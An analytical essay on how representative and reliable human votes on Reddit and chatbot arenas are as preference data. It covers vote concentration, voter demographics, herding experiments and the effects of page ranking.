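The 86% top-10% share can't show that voting on Reddit has become more concentrated since March 2009, when the share was 73% to 75%, because the two figures come from different kinds of samples. Mills had every valid vote from that month, while the public histories cover only people who found and turned on a setting called "make my votes public". Reddit's newer design makes the setting less prominent, so the histories probably over-represent longtime users who still know the old pages. They probably also leave out people who don't want strangers to see how they vote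 on politics or sexuality.

The sample includes only users who chose to publish their votes, so it could understate or overstate how concentrated voting is on Reddit. If only enthusiasts opted in, the sample would contain few occasional voters, and voting would look more equal than it is. If a few enthusiasts opted in alongside many people who rarely voted afterwards, voting would look less equal.

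The choice of subreddits probably exaggerates concentration. Someone who votes on football every day but only twice in the science forum is counted here as casting only two votes. The length of the record matters too, because a one-month count leaves out the lead that a heavy voter builds up over years.

He and colleagues describe the less active users in their sample as more typically lurkers, but these users had all voted at least once. Lurkers who never vote have no votes to publish, so the sample leaves them out.

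### The visitors who cannot vote

Mills could compare voters with visitors because Reddit gave him both numbers. There is no public count of voters on Reddit today, but until recently the company published a figure close to an upper limit on that count. Voting requires an account, so visitors who haven't logged in can read but not vote.

In the second quarter of 2026, Reddit averaged 52.6 million logged-in and 77.7 million logged-out visitors a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit ad revenue hits 762 million as stock drops*. About 60% of daily visitors therefore couldn't have voted during their visit. Logged-in visitors had grown by 7% in a year and logged-out visitors by 27%, which implies that the logged-out share had risen from about 55% a year earlier.

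The 60% of Reddit's readers who were logged out include some account holders, since people with accounts sometimes read without logging in, especially when they follow a link from a search engine on another device. In March 2009, fewer than 2% of visitors voted over the whole month, and the new figures give no reason to think that anywhere near all of the 40% who log in now vote.

The spring 2026 figures are also the last to separate logged-in from logged-out visitors, a split that Reddit (2026) told investors in July it would stop reporting. For the third quarter it gave only the total, which was again 130.3 million (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). Reddit warned that this total could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if search engines kept sending it fewer people.

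A larger change may follow, as Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced in October 2026 that the site would become "a primarily logged-in experience" after two decades of open reading. Rijo (2026) writes in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* that the first tests will take place outside the United States. Huffman's reasons included advertising income, protection against companies that copy Reddit's data without permission, and getting more people to join communities, comment and vote. The homepage will remain open to logged-out visitors, according to Fischer (2026) in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*.

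The plan could widen the voter pool, because people who have to create an account to read a thread can then vote on it with one click. But the voting rate could also rise without any new voters, so a higher rate shows wider participation only if the number of voters rises too. If 5 million people vote on a given day, they are about 4% of 130.3 million visitors. If all the logged-out visitors stayed away, the same 5 million would be nearly 10% of the remaining 52.6 million.

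### Votes per person in the arenas

The available counts suggest that votes are less concentrated in chatbot arenas than on Reddit, even though arenas attract people who come specifically to compare models and might be expected to have a small group of obsessive voters. However, these counts are less informative than they look.

The clearest figures come from 3D Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of 3D objects that unnamed AI models generated from the same picture. Voters have to log in, so the site can track an account across visits. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users over about a year. The median was 8 votes per user and the mean was 15.2. About 62% of users cast ten votes or fewer, 35% cast between 11 and 50, and 3.7% cast more than 50.

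Ebert concludes that participation is broad and that no small set of "super voters" dominates. The gap between average and median partly supports this. At 3D Arena, the average is about twice the median. In Mills's data, the average was 34 votes, more than six times the median of between two and five, which suggests that the most active voters cast a much larger share of the votes there.

But the published figures don't rule out that a minority cast most of the votes. They show only that about 300 users cast more than 50 votes each, and some of those users may have cast thousands. The top 10% cast 22% of all votes if votes were spread as evenly as the figures allow, and 70%, nearly as much as on Reddit, if everyone else voted as little as the figures allow. Ebert could settle the question by publishing the top 10%'s actual share.

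3D Arena also checks for fraud by testing whether a user's votes depart from the community's consensus by more than chance could explain. It flagged 31 accounts, about 0.4% of the total. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 20% of votes that Reddit rejected in 2009, because it counts accounts rather than votes and the two filters are designed to detect different things. 3D Arena's test can catch somebody who keeps promoting a weak model, but it can also catch a sincere voter with unusual taste, such as a professional who cares about an object's underlying structure when most people are looking at its surface.

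The test is weak against people who vote only a few times. The median user casts eight votes. If ordinary users side with the consensus 70% of the time, the probability that one would disagree with it on all eight votes by chance is about 1 in 15,000, and 3D Arena flags an account only when that probability is below 1 in 100,000. The test would therefore miss a campaign that spread its votes over many lightly used accounts.

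The best evidence for Arena comes from two public data releases, which *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses to study what people value in chatbots. The earlier release covers June to August 2024 and contains 106,134 votes from 49,382 users, an average of 2.1 each. Every user in it voted at least once, so the least active 90% cast at least 44,444 votes and the most active 10% cast at most 58% of the total.

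That is clearly below the Reddit figures, but two features of the data may make Arena look more equal than it is. An enthusiast who votes from several network addresses may be counted as several people. The release also probably contains only part of the votes the site collected, since it has about 100,000 votes for three months, while Arena's longer public log averages more than that each month. If a release keeps a third of the votes at random, a person who voted nine times shows up with about three, while many one-time voters disappear.

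The later release, from April to July 2025, contains 135,634 votes from 115,372 sessions, or about 1.2 votes per session. This low average doesn't show that people voted about equally often, because a session is one visit and Arena provides no way to link a person's visits. Someone who visited every evening for three months and voted once each time would count as about ninety voters.

| Data | Count of voters | Votes per voter | Share cast by the top 10% |
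|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit links, March 2009 (Mills) | 102,232 accounts | 34 | 73–75% |
| Reddit users with public votes (He and colleagues) | not stated | not stated | 86% |
| 3D Arena (Ebert) | 8,096 accounts | 15 | between 22% and 70% |
| Arena, summer 2024 (Caoui) | 49,382 users | 2.1 | at most 58% |
| Arena, spring and summer 2025 (Caoui) | 115,372 sessions | 1.2 | unknown, since repeat voters are hidden |

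A few voters measurably dominate the voting on Reddit links, but heavy voters probably have less influence on Arena's leaderboard. Favoring a particular model would also be harder there, because the site chooses which models to compare and hides their names.

An arena's voters can still be very unusual even if they all vote equally often. By mid-2025, as Caoui notes, hundreds of millions of people used chatbots every week. Arena had 115,372 sessions over roughly three months, which is fewer than one for every thousand of those people, even if each session came from a different person. The prompts suggest that Arena's visitors weren't typical. Mathematics and coding made up about 25% of Arena's English-language contests in 2024 and 17% in 2025, while their share on ChatGPT fell from 12% to 5%. Limiting each visitor to one vote would do little to close that gap, because it reflects who came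 to the site.

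## Finding out who the voters are

Votes on Reddit and Arena don't include the voter's age, education or occupation, so the surest way to find out who votes is to ask. A platform could survey a random sample of its voters and another of its remaining users, then compare the two. No survey of this kind seems to be public for either site. Researchers have instead surveyed Reddit's users, observed who comments there, and asked a few dozen people what they would upvote. For chatbot arenas, they have little evidence except the prompts.

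### Reddit's American users

Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) is the best recent source on who uses Reddit in the United States. The center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,511 adults between January and June 2026. People could answer online, by mail or by phone, which helps because an online-only survey would miss many people who rarely use the internet. A quarter of adults said they used Reddit.

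Dividing a group's rate of use by the overall rate gives its representation ratio:

representation ratio = share of the group that uses the site / share of all adults who use it

A ratio of 1 means the group is as common among users as in the population. For adults under 30, the ratio is 40% divided by 25%, or 1.6. If a fifth of all adults are under 30, they make up about a third of Reddit's adult users, since 0.2 × 1.6 is 0.32. The table applies the formula to Pew Research Center's published rates.

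| Group of US adults | Use Reddit | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Aged 30–49 | 35% | 1.4 |
| Aged 50–64 | 18% | 0.72 |
| Aged 65 or over | 6% | 0.24 |
| Men | 27% | 1.08 |
| Women | 23% | 0.92 |
| College graduates | 36% | 1.44 |
| High school or less | 12% | 0.48 |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 36% | 1.44 |
| Household income under $30,000 | 16% | 0.64 |
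| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 32% | 1.28 |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 20% | 0.8 |

Reddit use varies much more with age and education than with sex. A college graduate is three times as likely to use Reddit as someone whose education ended with high school. In the suburbs, 29% of people use it, compared with 16% in rural areas. We can't multiply these ratios to estimate how likely a young graduate or an elderly Republican is to use Reddit, because the groups overlap. For instance, some of the gap between the parties may be due to differences in age or education.

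Among American adults, men are less than 1.2 times as likely as women to use Reddit. If the country had equal numbers of men and women, 54% of its Reddit users would be men. Even that small difference is uncertain, since the margin of error is 1.8 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each sex. Reddit long had a reputation as a site where four users in five were men, which can't be true of its American adult users today because men would have to be four times as likely as women to use it.

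The reputation may have been closer to the truth when the site was smaller. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 11% of American adults used Reddit in 2019, 18% in 2021 and 26% in 2025 (part of the growth may be due to a change of method, since Pew stopped relying on phone interviews in 2023). Older vote data therefore come from a different mix of people. Mills's vote data are from 2009 and the Stanford dataset is from 2022, so a survey taken in 2026 is weak evidence about who was voting then.

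The survey also covers only adults in the United States. Reddit has many users abroad, and their votes count just as much.

Even estimates of how many Americans use Reddit vary between surveys. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put the share at 45% in summer 2025, when the center's figure was 26%. Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults, with a margin of error of about three points, so chance can't explain the gap. Both surveys counted anyone who ever uses the site. However, Verasight recruited some of its panel through online advertising or similar targeting, which probably reaches people who spend more time online. The gap between the surveys also makes the ratios in the table uncertain. If 45% of adults use Reddit, a ratio of 1.6 for under-30s would require about 73% of them to use it.

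### Why users are a poor stand-in for voters

"Ever uses Reddit" covers both a moderator who votes all day and someone who once followed a search result. Bonnett (2026), in *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media*, suggests that people go to Reddit for advice from humans instead of an AI. This is a journalist's guess, but it describes a common kind of visit, in which the reader finds the answer and leaves without voting. As the previous section explained, most daily visitors aren't logged in, so they couldn't vote anyway.

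Getting from users to voters requires one more number for each group, which is how likely its members are to vote once they are on the site:

ratio among voters = ratio among users × (voting rate of the group's users / voting rate of all users)

The survey supplies the first factor, but no survey measures the second, how likely users are to vote, which could easily matter more. Suppose again that the country has equal numbers of men and women, so that 54% of Reddit's American users are male. If male users were twice as likely to vote as female users, 70% of American voters on Reddit would be men. If female users were twice as likely, only 37% would be. A group's share of the votes also depends on a third factor, the number of votes each voter casts.

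On social media in general, active users can differ from users as a whole. The polling company Morning Consult found that 57% of social media users went there for entertainment at least once a day, while 33% posted that often. Among Generation Z, people born from the late 1990s onwards, 74% went for entertainment at least daily, but only 31% posted that often, slightly less than among all users. If voting on Reddit followed the same pattern, under-30s would make up no larger a share of voters than of users.

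Morning Consult also found that, across all social media, men, millennials and Republicans were the most likely to post daily. Reddit's users lean Democratic, so a developer who knew only that might misjudge the politics of its most active members, although the Republicans who post every day may be doing so on other sites.

Belonging to an online community is perhaps closer to voting than merely using a site is. *Online Community and Connection in America* (Anderson, 2026) reports that nearly four in ten American adults belong to one, such as a Facebook group or a Reddit forum. Among those under 30, about half do, roughly 1.3 times the overall rate. Young adults are over-represented, but by less than among Reddit's users.

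The gap between using social media and taking part in it may also be growing. *Social media doesn't feel social anymore* (Fisher, 2026) cites figures from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. The share of British adults who actively post, comment or share fell from 61% in 2024 to 49%, although 89% still use at least one platform every day. That list doesn't mention likes or upvotes, so voting may have declined less than posting.

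### An experiment on who speaks up

Most studies of active users start with what people have posted, so they leave out people who never posted. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen avoided this in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) by recruiting members before the community existed. They placed advertisements on Reddit, surveyed the people who responded, and admitted 520 Americans to six private subreddits of about 87 members each. Over four weeks in June and July 2024, the researchers posted 20 political statements in each group, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Members answered weekly surveys about the discussions.

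The sample had 251 men, 239 women and 30 nonbinary people, with an average age of 43. Most were liberal, educated and very interested in politics, so the results apply best to people who already follow political forums.

The 331 members who commented wrote 5,819 comments, and the most active wrote 114. The other 189 members, or 36%, wrote none. The team counted people as lurkers only if they were still answering surveys but not commenting, which excluded those who had dropped out of the study. It then analysed whether a person wrote anything separately from how much they wrote after starting.

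No demographic trait predicted who stayed silent. Lurkers differed from commenters mainly in their view of the group, which they were more likely to find toxic and polarized and less likely to find respectful, knowledgeable or enjoyable. Among commenters, men wrote more, as did people who were more interested in politics or said they often commented online. Counting only how many men and women commented would have missed the men's larger share of the discussion.

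Surprisingly, the heaviest commenters, like the lurkers, tended to describe the discussions as toxic and the other members as polarized and poorly informed. Oswald and colleagues conclude that hostility drives some people away and attracts others. But the surveys asked for people's impressions during the experiment, so those who wrote a lot may instead have gotten into more arguments and then reported more hostility. The comments were quite civil by the team's automated measure, averaging 0.11 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. A group's measured toxicity correlated only weakly (0.15) with the toxicity its members perceived, so people's sensitivity to hostility seems to have mattered as well as the hostility itself.

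The researchers also tried to make participation more equal. In two groups, they offered members $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, up to $40. In another two, they reminded members to stay civil and turned on Reddit's automatic filters. The last two groups had neither. Payment spread the comments more evenly, though many people still wrote little or nothing. The reminders made no detectable difference to participation, and neither measure made comments less toxic. With only two groups for each treatment, chance differences in how groups developed could have hidden a modest effect. The comments were also so polite from the start that there was little for the reminders to improve.

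All of this concerns comments, so someone who upvoted every day but never commented counts as a lurker in this study. The researchers had created the forum, knew every member's age, sex and politics, and collected the score of each comment, but they couldn't tell which members had voted because Reddit doesn't reveal it.

People whose earlier comments had scored above 1, the starting value, wrote more on later days than people whose comments had scored below it. This analysis was exploratory, and the pattern may arise because good writers are both more popular and more persistent. But if upvotes encourage people to stay, current voters help choose who will be active later. A forum's voters could then become more alike over time, even if the advertisement that brought in new members reached a wide range of people.

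### What people say they would upvote

In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) directly asked 58 active members of twelve political subreddits, including 21 Democrats and 21 Republicans, about posting and upvoting. The "spiral of silence" is a theory that people keep quiet when they think they are in the minority, which makes their view look even rarer and discourages others who share it. Each participant chose which of two opposing views they held on topics such as abortion rights and military spending. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to post that view in a particular subreddit and to upvote someone else's comment expressing it.

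The average rating was 5.5 for upvoting and 3.9 for posting, so votes probably include people whom a count of comments would miss. When participants were unlikely to post a view they held, they would still upvote it 66% of the time if they thought it was the majority view and 53% of the time if they thought it was a minority view.

Even so, posting and upvoting attract many of the same people. Participants who posted more often were also more willing to upvote, and this link was nearly as strong as the one between how often they posted and how willing they were to post the view in question. This is the best available reason to think that findings about commenters also tell us something about voters. It is also a reason to doubt that everyone votes equally often because clicking is easy.

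Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in willingness to upvote by sex, race or party, but with only 58 people, the study could have missed large differences. Its best estimate was that men were 0.12 points less willing than women and nonbinary people, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Account age made no clear difference either, whereas in Mills's 2009 data, people with long-standing accounts did much of the early voting. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because people with older accounts may vote earlier or in more threads without being more willing to upvote a view they agree with.

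People's opinions may have more effect than their demographics on whether they vote. Participants were likely to upvote 83% of the views they thought most of the subreddit shared, but only 65% of the views they thought it didn't. After the researchers accounted for other differences, such as how strongly people held a view, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. If that gap is real, a score understates support for unpopular opinions even among people who vote, because they withhold some upvotes from those opinions.

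In the experiment by Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, commenters who saw their own views as far from the group's wrote more. Perhaps being in the minority silences many people but makes the few who do speak write more. Also, one study counted real comments, while the other asked about imaginary ones. People are often wrong about what they would do, and they can say they would upvote a comment without having to do it. Linking recorded votes to a survey of the voters would resolve the question, but only Reddit could easily supply the votes.

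### Guessing at Arena's voters from their prompts

Chen and colleagues describe the people who judge models on Arena as "a large and changing public", and it is hard to be much more specific. The records that Caoui used don't include anyone's sex, age or occupation. Some blogs report that 80% of Arena's voters are male, but that number can't have come from these records and deserves no weight without a survey to support it.

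Caoui, an economist who has studied the data, describes the visitors as a specialised group that includes researchers, engineers and early adopters with technical interests. This is an informed judgement, and when people vote and what they ask support it indirectly. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper in which the founders introduced the site, reports that more than 90,000 users had voted by January 2024. The site was receiving one or two thousand votes a day, with spikes whenever it added new models or updated the leaderboard. People who turn up for a new model are probably following AI news.

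Language gives only a rough idea of where voters come from, since a prompt in English could come from India or the United States. In that early period, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. In the public releases that Caoui studied, English accounted for 54% of contests in summer 2024 and 53% in spring and summer 2025. These releases may not perfectly represent the site's traffic, but the shift is large. A researcher who keeps only the English contests, as many studies do for convenience, now discards almost half of the votes.

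Caoui also used a language model to sort the English prompts by topic:

| Topic | Summer 2024 | Spring and summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 33% | 41% |
| Writing | 23% | 14% |
| Practical guidance | 10% | 19% |
| Coding | 14% | 13% |
| Mathematics | 11% | 4% |
| Casual conversation | 4% | 4% |

Practical guidance, writing and seeking information are also the most popular uses of ChatGPT, so Arena's visitors partly resemble other chatbot users. The main difference is Arena's larger share of technical questions. In 2024, technical prompts were about twice as common on Arena as on ChatGPT, and by 2025 they were more than three times as common. Arena's share fell over that period, mostly because people asked far fewer mathematics questions, but ChatGPT's share fell by a larger proportion.

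Those ratios compare prompts, so drawing conclusions about people from them takes some care. An engineer may ask Arena for a recipe, and a student with no interest in programming may paste in a coding exercise. People also visit an arena partly to try out models, and Termignon and colleagues point out that such visitors may write short, simplified prompts as tests rather than ask for help they need. Some of the mathematics prompts in the table may therefore have come from people who didn't need the answer but had heard that chatbots were bad at arithmetic. The sharp fall in mathematics prompts would fit this explanation, since people have less reason to set a test that most models pass.

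The topic of a prompt is the easiest thing to adjust for. Caoui considers Arena's unusual mix of prompts a lesser problem than its unusual users, because an analyst can compare votes within each topic and then weight the topics by their share of ChatGPT use. This corrects the mix of topics but doesn't change who voted. If most people who vote on coding answers are professional programmers, giving coding votes less weight doesn't show what beginners would have preferred.

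A study of a rival platform hints at how self-selected Arena's regular voters are. *GameArena* (2024) introduced a site that tests chatbots through games, and its makers recruited 100 people online to try both sites. Only 45% enjoyed voting in Arena and fewer than 40% were satisfied with the experience, while more than 70% liked the games. The makers had an obvious interest in this result, and people assigned to try a site may enjoy it less than people who seek it out. The second caveat also makes the result informative, because if most recruited people don't enjoy comparing chatbots, then those who do it regularly and without pay have an uncommon taste, at least for the activity itself.

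There is still a case for listening to such people. Caoui argues that Arena's visitors are probably heavy chatbot users who account for a noticeable share of all use. How representative they are depends on whether the target population is people or conversations. Someone who has fifty chatbot conversations a day counts the same as someone who has one in a population of people, but fifty times as much in a population of conversations. A company that wants to improve its typical answer could reasonably give heavy users more weight, but one that wants to know what most of its customers like could not.

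### France's arena and its volunteers

Termignon and colleagues write that voters on compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena, are self-selected and lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools. They say that publicizing the arena through schools and other institutions reinforces this profile. The team chose not to collect information about age, education or occupation, in order to protect privacy and make it easy for anyone to take part. As a result, nobody can measure how strong the lean is or correct for it.

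About 89% of the arena's data is in French. This helps balance collections dominated by English, but it doesn't show how many voters live in France. Publicity for the site may also encourage people to ask about French language and culture more than they would in daily life.

The prompt topics suggest that many visitors come from schools and universities. Science and technology make up 18% of the prompt categories and education another 14%, and the team suspects that heavy use in schools and universities has inflated both. Its plan to bring in more than a million students through the Pix course would inflate them further. Work is probably under-represented, because the site warns people that it may publish their prompts, and few lawyers or doctors would paste in a confidential case. A reward model trained on these votes would learn more about what makes a good explanation for a student than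 what makes a good draft contract.

Some votes may not be one person's independent choice. The team has developed a workshop called *Les Duels de l'IA*, in which a group discusses the models' answers, and more than 1,400 people have signed up for the materials to run it. A group might agree on a choice and submit a single vote, or its members might vote separately after influencing one another. The published records don't distinguish either case from a person voting alone.

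The team is considering optional questions about what kind of user someone is and how familiar they are with AI. Even rough answers would allow the first direct comparison between enthusiasts and newcomers on the site. Asking the questions before people vote would be most useful, because the team could then also learn something about those who answer but leave without voting.

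## Checking whether a score reflects independent judgement

When a French workshop group discusses two answers before voting, its members influence one another. Reddit voters mostly don't confer, but they see the effects of earlier votes, because the site puts high-scoring posts and comments near the top and usually shows their scores. Some of a comment's upvotes may therefore reflect its position on the page or its visible score rather than what people thought of the text.

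### How early votes multiply

A new Reddit post starts in a list of recent submissions that few people look at. If those few upvote it, Reddit moves it to lists with more readers, whose upvotes move it higher still. If the first viewers pass over it, most users never get a chance to vote on it.

*Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) used a browser extension to record 309 volunteers' Reddit activity for a year. The volunteers changed the order of a list on only 3% of page loads, and about two-thirds of those changes put the newest posts first. Early voting is also much less common than voting in general. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) surveyed players of an online game and found that 63.4% said they voted on posts, but only 12.9% said they voted in the list of new ones. The players had chosen to take part, and 60% called themselves heavy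 Reddit users, so the share of all users who vote in that list is probably lower.

An older version of Reddit's ranking formula, which Coderwall, a site for programmers, reproduces, gives an idea of how much these people's votes count. For a post with a positive score, the formula was

rank value = log₁₀(score) + t / 45,000

where t is the time of posting in seconds, counted from a fixed date. A post starts with a score of 1, whose logarithm is 0. Nine upvotes bring the score to 10 and add 1 to the rank value, as much as being posted 12.5 hours later would. Adding another 1 takes ninety more upvotes, so the first nine voters lift a post as far as the next ninety.

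A downvote could do more damage. If the first voter downvoted a post, its score fell to 0 and the code then ignored its posting time. The post then ranked below every post with a positive score until someone browsing new submissions upvoted it.

Reddit now keeps its ranking methods secret, but outsiders can still observe the results. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts of r/popular, a feed open to every visitor, every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. They compared posts of similar age, rank and earlier activity. Posts that had drawn more than 11 comments in the past ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up. Posts that had just moved up received comments at an 8% higher rate, or 10% if they had climbed at least five places. Activity and rank reinforced each other, but the study measured the effect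 of rank on comments, and voters may react to rank more or less strongly than commenters do.

### Experiments with a single vote

A comment with a high score may keep gaining upvotes because voters copy each other or simply because the comment is good. To separate the two explanations, researchers have cast votes at random and observed how people voted afterwards.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran an experiment on an unnamed news site resembling Reddit. Between December 2010 and May 2011, they gave 4,049 new comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. The next viewer was 32% more likely to upvote a comment that had received the planted upvote. MIT News reports that these comments ended with scores 25% higher than the untouched ones.

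The 25% increase adds less than one point to an average comment, because the comments received 308,515 ratings, or about three each. That difference still matters in a dataset where a one-point lead decides the label.

The site listed comments by time, not by score, so the planted upvote didn't move a comment up the page. Viewers must have responded to the score itself. The upvote could have changed their opinion of the comment or attracted different voters who like most things. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team followed the same users over time to distinguish these explanations. The planted votes made people more likely to vote, but the team found little sign that they attracted more generous voters. Within groups of users, the proportion of upvotes changed, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

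Planted downvotes had no lasting effect overall. They prompted some people to add another downvote, but others upvoted the comment to correct what looked like an unfair judgement. The herding after upvotes depended on the subject. It appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, information technology, "fun" or general news. Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern, and it comes from a single site, so a developer shouldn't assume that votes on technical answers are free of herding.

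Tim Weninger, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, and his student Maria Glenski ran a similar experiment on Reddit, described in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016). From September 2013 to January 2014, a program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. Four days later, the program recorded the post's score, and the researchers removed their own vote from it. A second program did the same with comments.

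| Where the vote was planted | Items | After one upvote | After one downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site (Muchnik and colleagues) | 101,281 | final score 25% higher | no lasting change |
| Reddit posts (Glenski and Weninger) | 93,019 | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit comments (Glenski and Weninger) | 96,486 | no significant change in the average | 37% lower |

Most posts in each group ended with a score of 2 or less. The average rose mainly because the planted upvote helped a few posts become very popular. Upvoted posts were 7.9% more likely than untouched ones to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000, although the second figure is rather uncertain because so few posts get that far. Sieff (2017), in *Your (social media) votes matter*, describes this effect as a better chance of reaching the front page, but the experiment measured only scores, since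 each user's front page is different.

Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain to visibility, because an upvote on Reddit raises a post's position on the page as well as its score. Visibility may also explain why downvotes did lasting harm to comments on Reddit but not on the other site. Readers can correct an unfair downvote only if they see the comment. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a busy thread one downvote could push a comment out of sight.

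In the comment experiment, however, each comment should have had the same chance of joining any group, but the groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance would almost never produce a gap of even a thousand, so something else affected which comments entered the groups or stayed in them. The 37% figure is therefore less reliable than the results for posts, whose three groups were nearly equal in size.

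A commenter's name can also affect the votes a comment gets. *Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment that randomly showed or hid the names of contributors on a news site. When names were visible, people voted faster, favoured authors with a good reputation, and returned votes to people who had voted for them. Authors may have earned their reputations by writing well, but a vote based on reputation adds little evidence about the comment itself.

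### Position on the page

In the browser logs, people were about four times as likely to interact with the post at the top of a list as with the tenth. Part of that difference must come from quality, since better posts tend to rise. To find the effect of position alone, researchers have to show people the same posts in different orders.

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested how a post's rank affects whether people choose to read it. Each of 585 American Reddit users saw three screenshots of r/popular, each showing ten posts, and picked one to three posts from each screenshot to read further. The researchers rotated the posts so that each one appeared at every rank for some participants. Participants chose the post in the top position 628 times and the post in the tenth 426 times. Moving a post from first place to somewhere between sixth and tenth cut its odds of being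 chosen by roughly 40%.

Only 27 of the 585 participants said a post's position had influenced them, while 550 mentioned content. A survey asking voters whether they follow the crowd would therefore miss much of the problem. But position made no detectable difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was. It seems to affect people's choice of which posts to consider more than their opinion of those posts.

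Showing roughly half of the participants the numbers of upvotes and comments made no significant difference to their choices. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result from Muchnik and colleagues, who studied votes on obscure comments with hardly any ratings, where a single point is new information. This experiment studied clicks on posts that were all popular already. Its estimate was also imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a 23% fall in the odds of a click to a 63% rise.

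### Voting without reading

The browser logs also recorded what people did before they voted. About half of the volunteers voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions with the site. The volunteers rated 41,540 posts, and 73% of the time they hadn't first opened the post or its comments. Nearly a third of the voters opened one or the other before less than 20% of their votes, and only 17% did so before at least 80% of them. Frequent voters were no more likely than occasional ones to skip this step, so discarding the votes of the most active people wouldn't have solved the problem of people voting on posts they hadn't opened.

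Glenski and colleagues conclude that votes probably depend heavily on the headline. Some of these votes were reasonable, since a joke may be complete in its title, or a reader may have seen the article elsewhere. The volunteers were self-selected, and the extension recorded only what they did while logged in through a desktop-style browser.

The problem is less serious for training data built from comments, because voters usually have the comment's text in front of them. But they may not have read the rest of the thread, including the reply that a dataset later labels as worse.

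### The same link, submitted twice

Students of the researcher Eric Gilbert complained that links they posted on Reddit got little attention but succeeded when someone else posted them later. Gilbert checked how often this happened. Nieman Lab (2013) reports that 52% of the links that reached Reddit's front page had been posted at least once before by a different user and overlooked.

The page behind the link was the same each time, so its quality can't explain why it failed once and succeeded later. The difference must have come from the title, the hour, the forum or the few people looking at new posts. Gilbert's figure covers only links that eventually did well, and a link that many people submit gets many chances. The figure leaves out good links that failed once and that nobody posted again.

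By coincidence, Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, also reports 52%, but as the share of all sampled posts that never rose above their starting score. Olson counts posts with mostly downvotes as ignored, although somebody must have seen them. Even so, a low score on Reddit often means that hardly anyone saw the post, so a developer who treats low-scoring posts as examples of what people dislike will train a model on many wrong labels.

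### Reddit's scores against blind judgements

If early luck matters this much, a score might contain almost no information about what people like. The game GuessTheKarma was designed to test this. It showed players two images from the same subreddit, with their titles, and asked which they preferred and which had received more votes on Reddit. Players saw the scores only after answering. In about a week in 2017, 2,660 people made 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs, about 50 per pair.

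A majority of players preferred the higher-scoring image in 68% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The result depended heavily on the gap between the scores. When one image came from the top 5% of its subreddit and the other from the bottom half, the majority preferred the higher-scoring one almost 90% of the time. Among images that had all done well, differences in score did little to predict which one players preferred.

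Individual players agreed with Reddit's order in only 54% of their judgements. This sounds damning, but much of the disagreement was among the players themselves. Suppose that a share m of players sided with the majority in a typical pair, and that this share was the same whether Reddit had the order right or wrong. Then

0.68 × m + 0.32 × (1 − m) = 0.54

which gives m ≈ 0.61. Even a perfect ranking, which always put the majority's favourite first, would have matched only about 61% of individual judgements. With around 50 players per pair, some narrow majorities were also luck, so no set of scores could have matched all of them.

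The 68% may not apply elsewhere, for several reasons. At least one image in every pair came from the top quarter of its subreddit, because test players had complained that two low-scoring images were impossible to tell apart. Such pairs are common on Reddit, and the scores would presumably do worse on them. Few pairs had very different scores, so the figure of almost 90% is less certain than the overall one. Many players came from a forum about games, and their taste may have differed from that of the original voters, though Glenski and colleagues found no significant difference between heavy Reddit users and people who didn't use the site. The study also covered only pictures. Votes on answers to technical questions might be more reliable, because some answers work and others don't, or less reliable, because judging them takes effort.

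### Three checks on forum data

One way to test forum votes for these distortions is to compare only replies posted within, say, ten minutes of each other, which is stricter than the Stanford team's rule that a later comment has to win. Anyone planning to use the votes can then count how often the earlier reply in each pair has the higher score. If the earlier reply wins far more than half the time, a head start is probably still influencing the labels, although people who reply quickly may also know more.

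A second check is how many people saw a comment. Public datasets rarely record this, so the data user has to infer it from the number of votes, the size of the thread and the comment's place in it. A reply that arrived after hundreds of others and still has its starting score is best treated as missing data. Requiring a minimum score is a poor substitute for estimating how many people saw the comment, because it keeps whatever the early voters promoted. It also helps to know whether the forum hid its scores. Since 2013, Reddit's moderators have been able to hide comment scores for a fixed period, as Tausczik and Cupani explain in a comparison of 68 programming and data science communities. People voting during that period can't react to the score, though they may still react to the comment's position.

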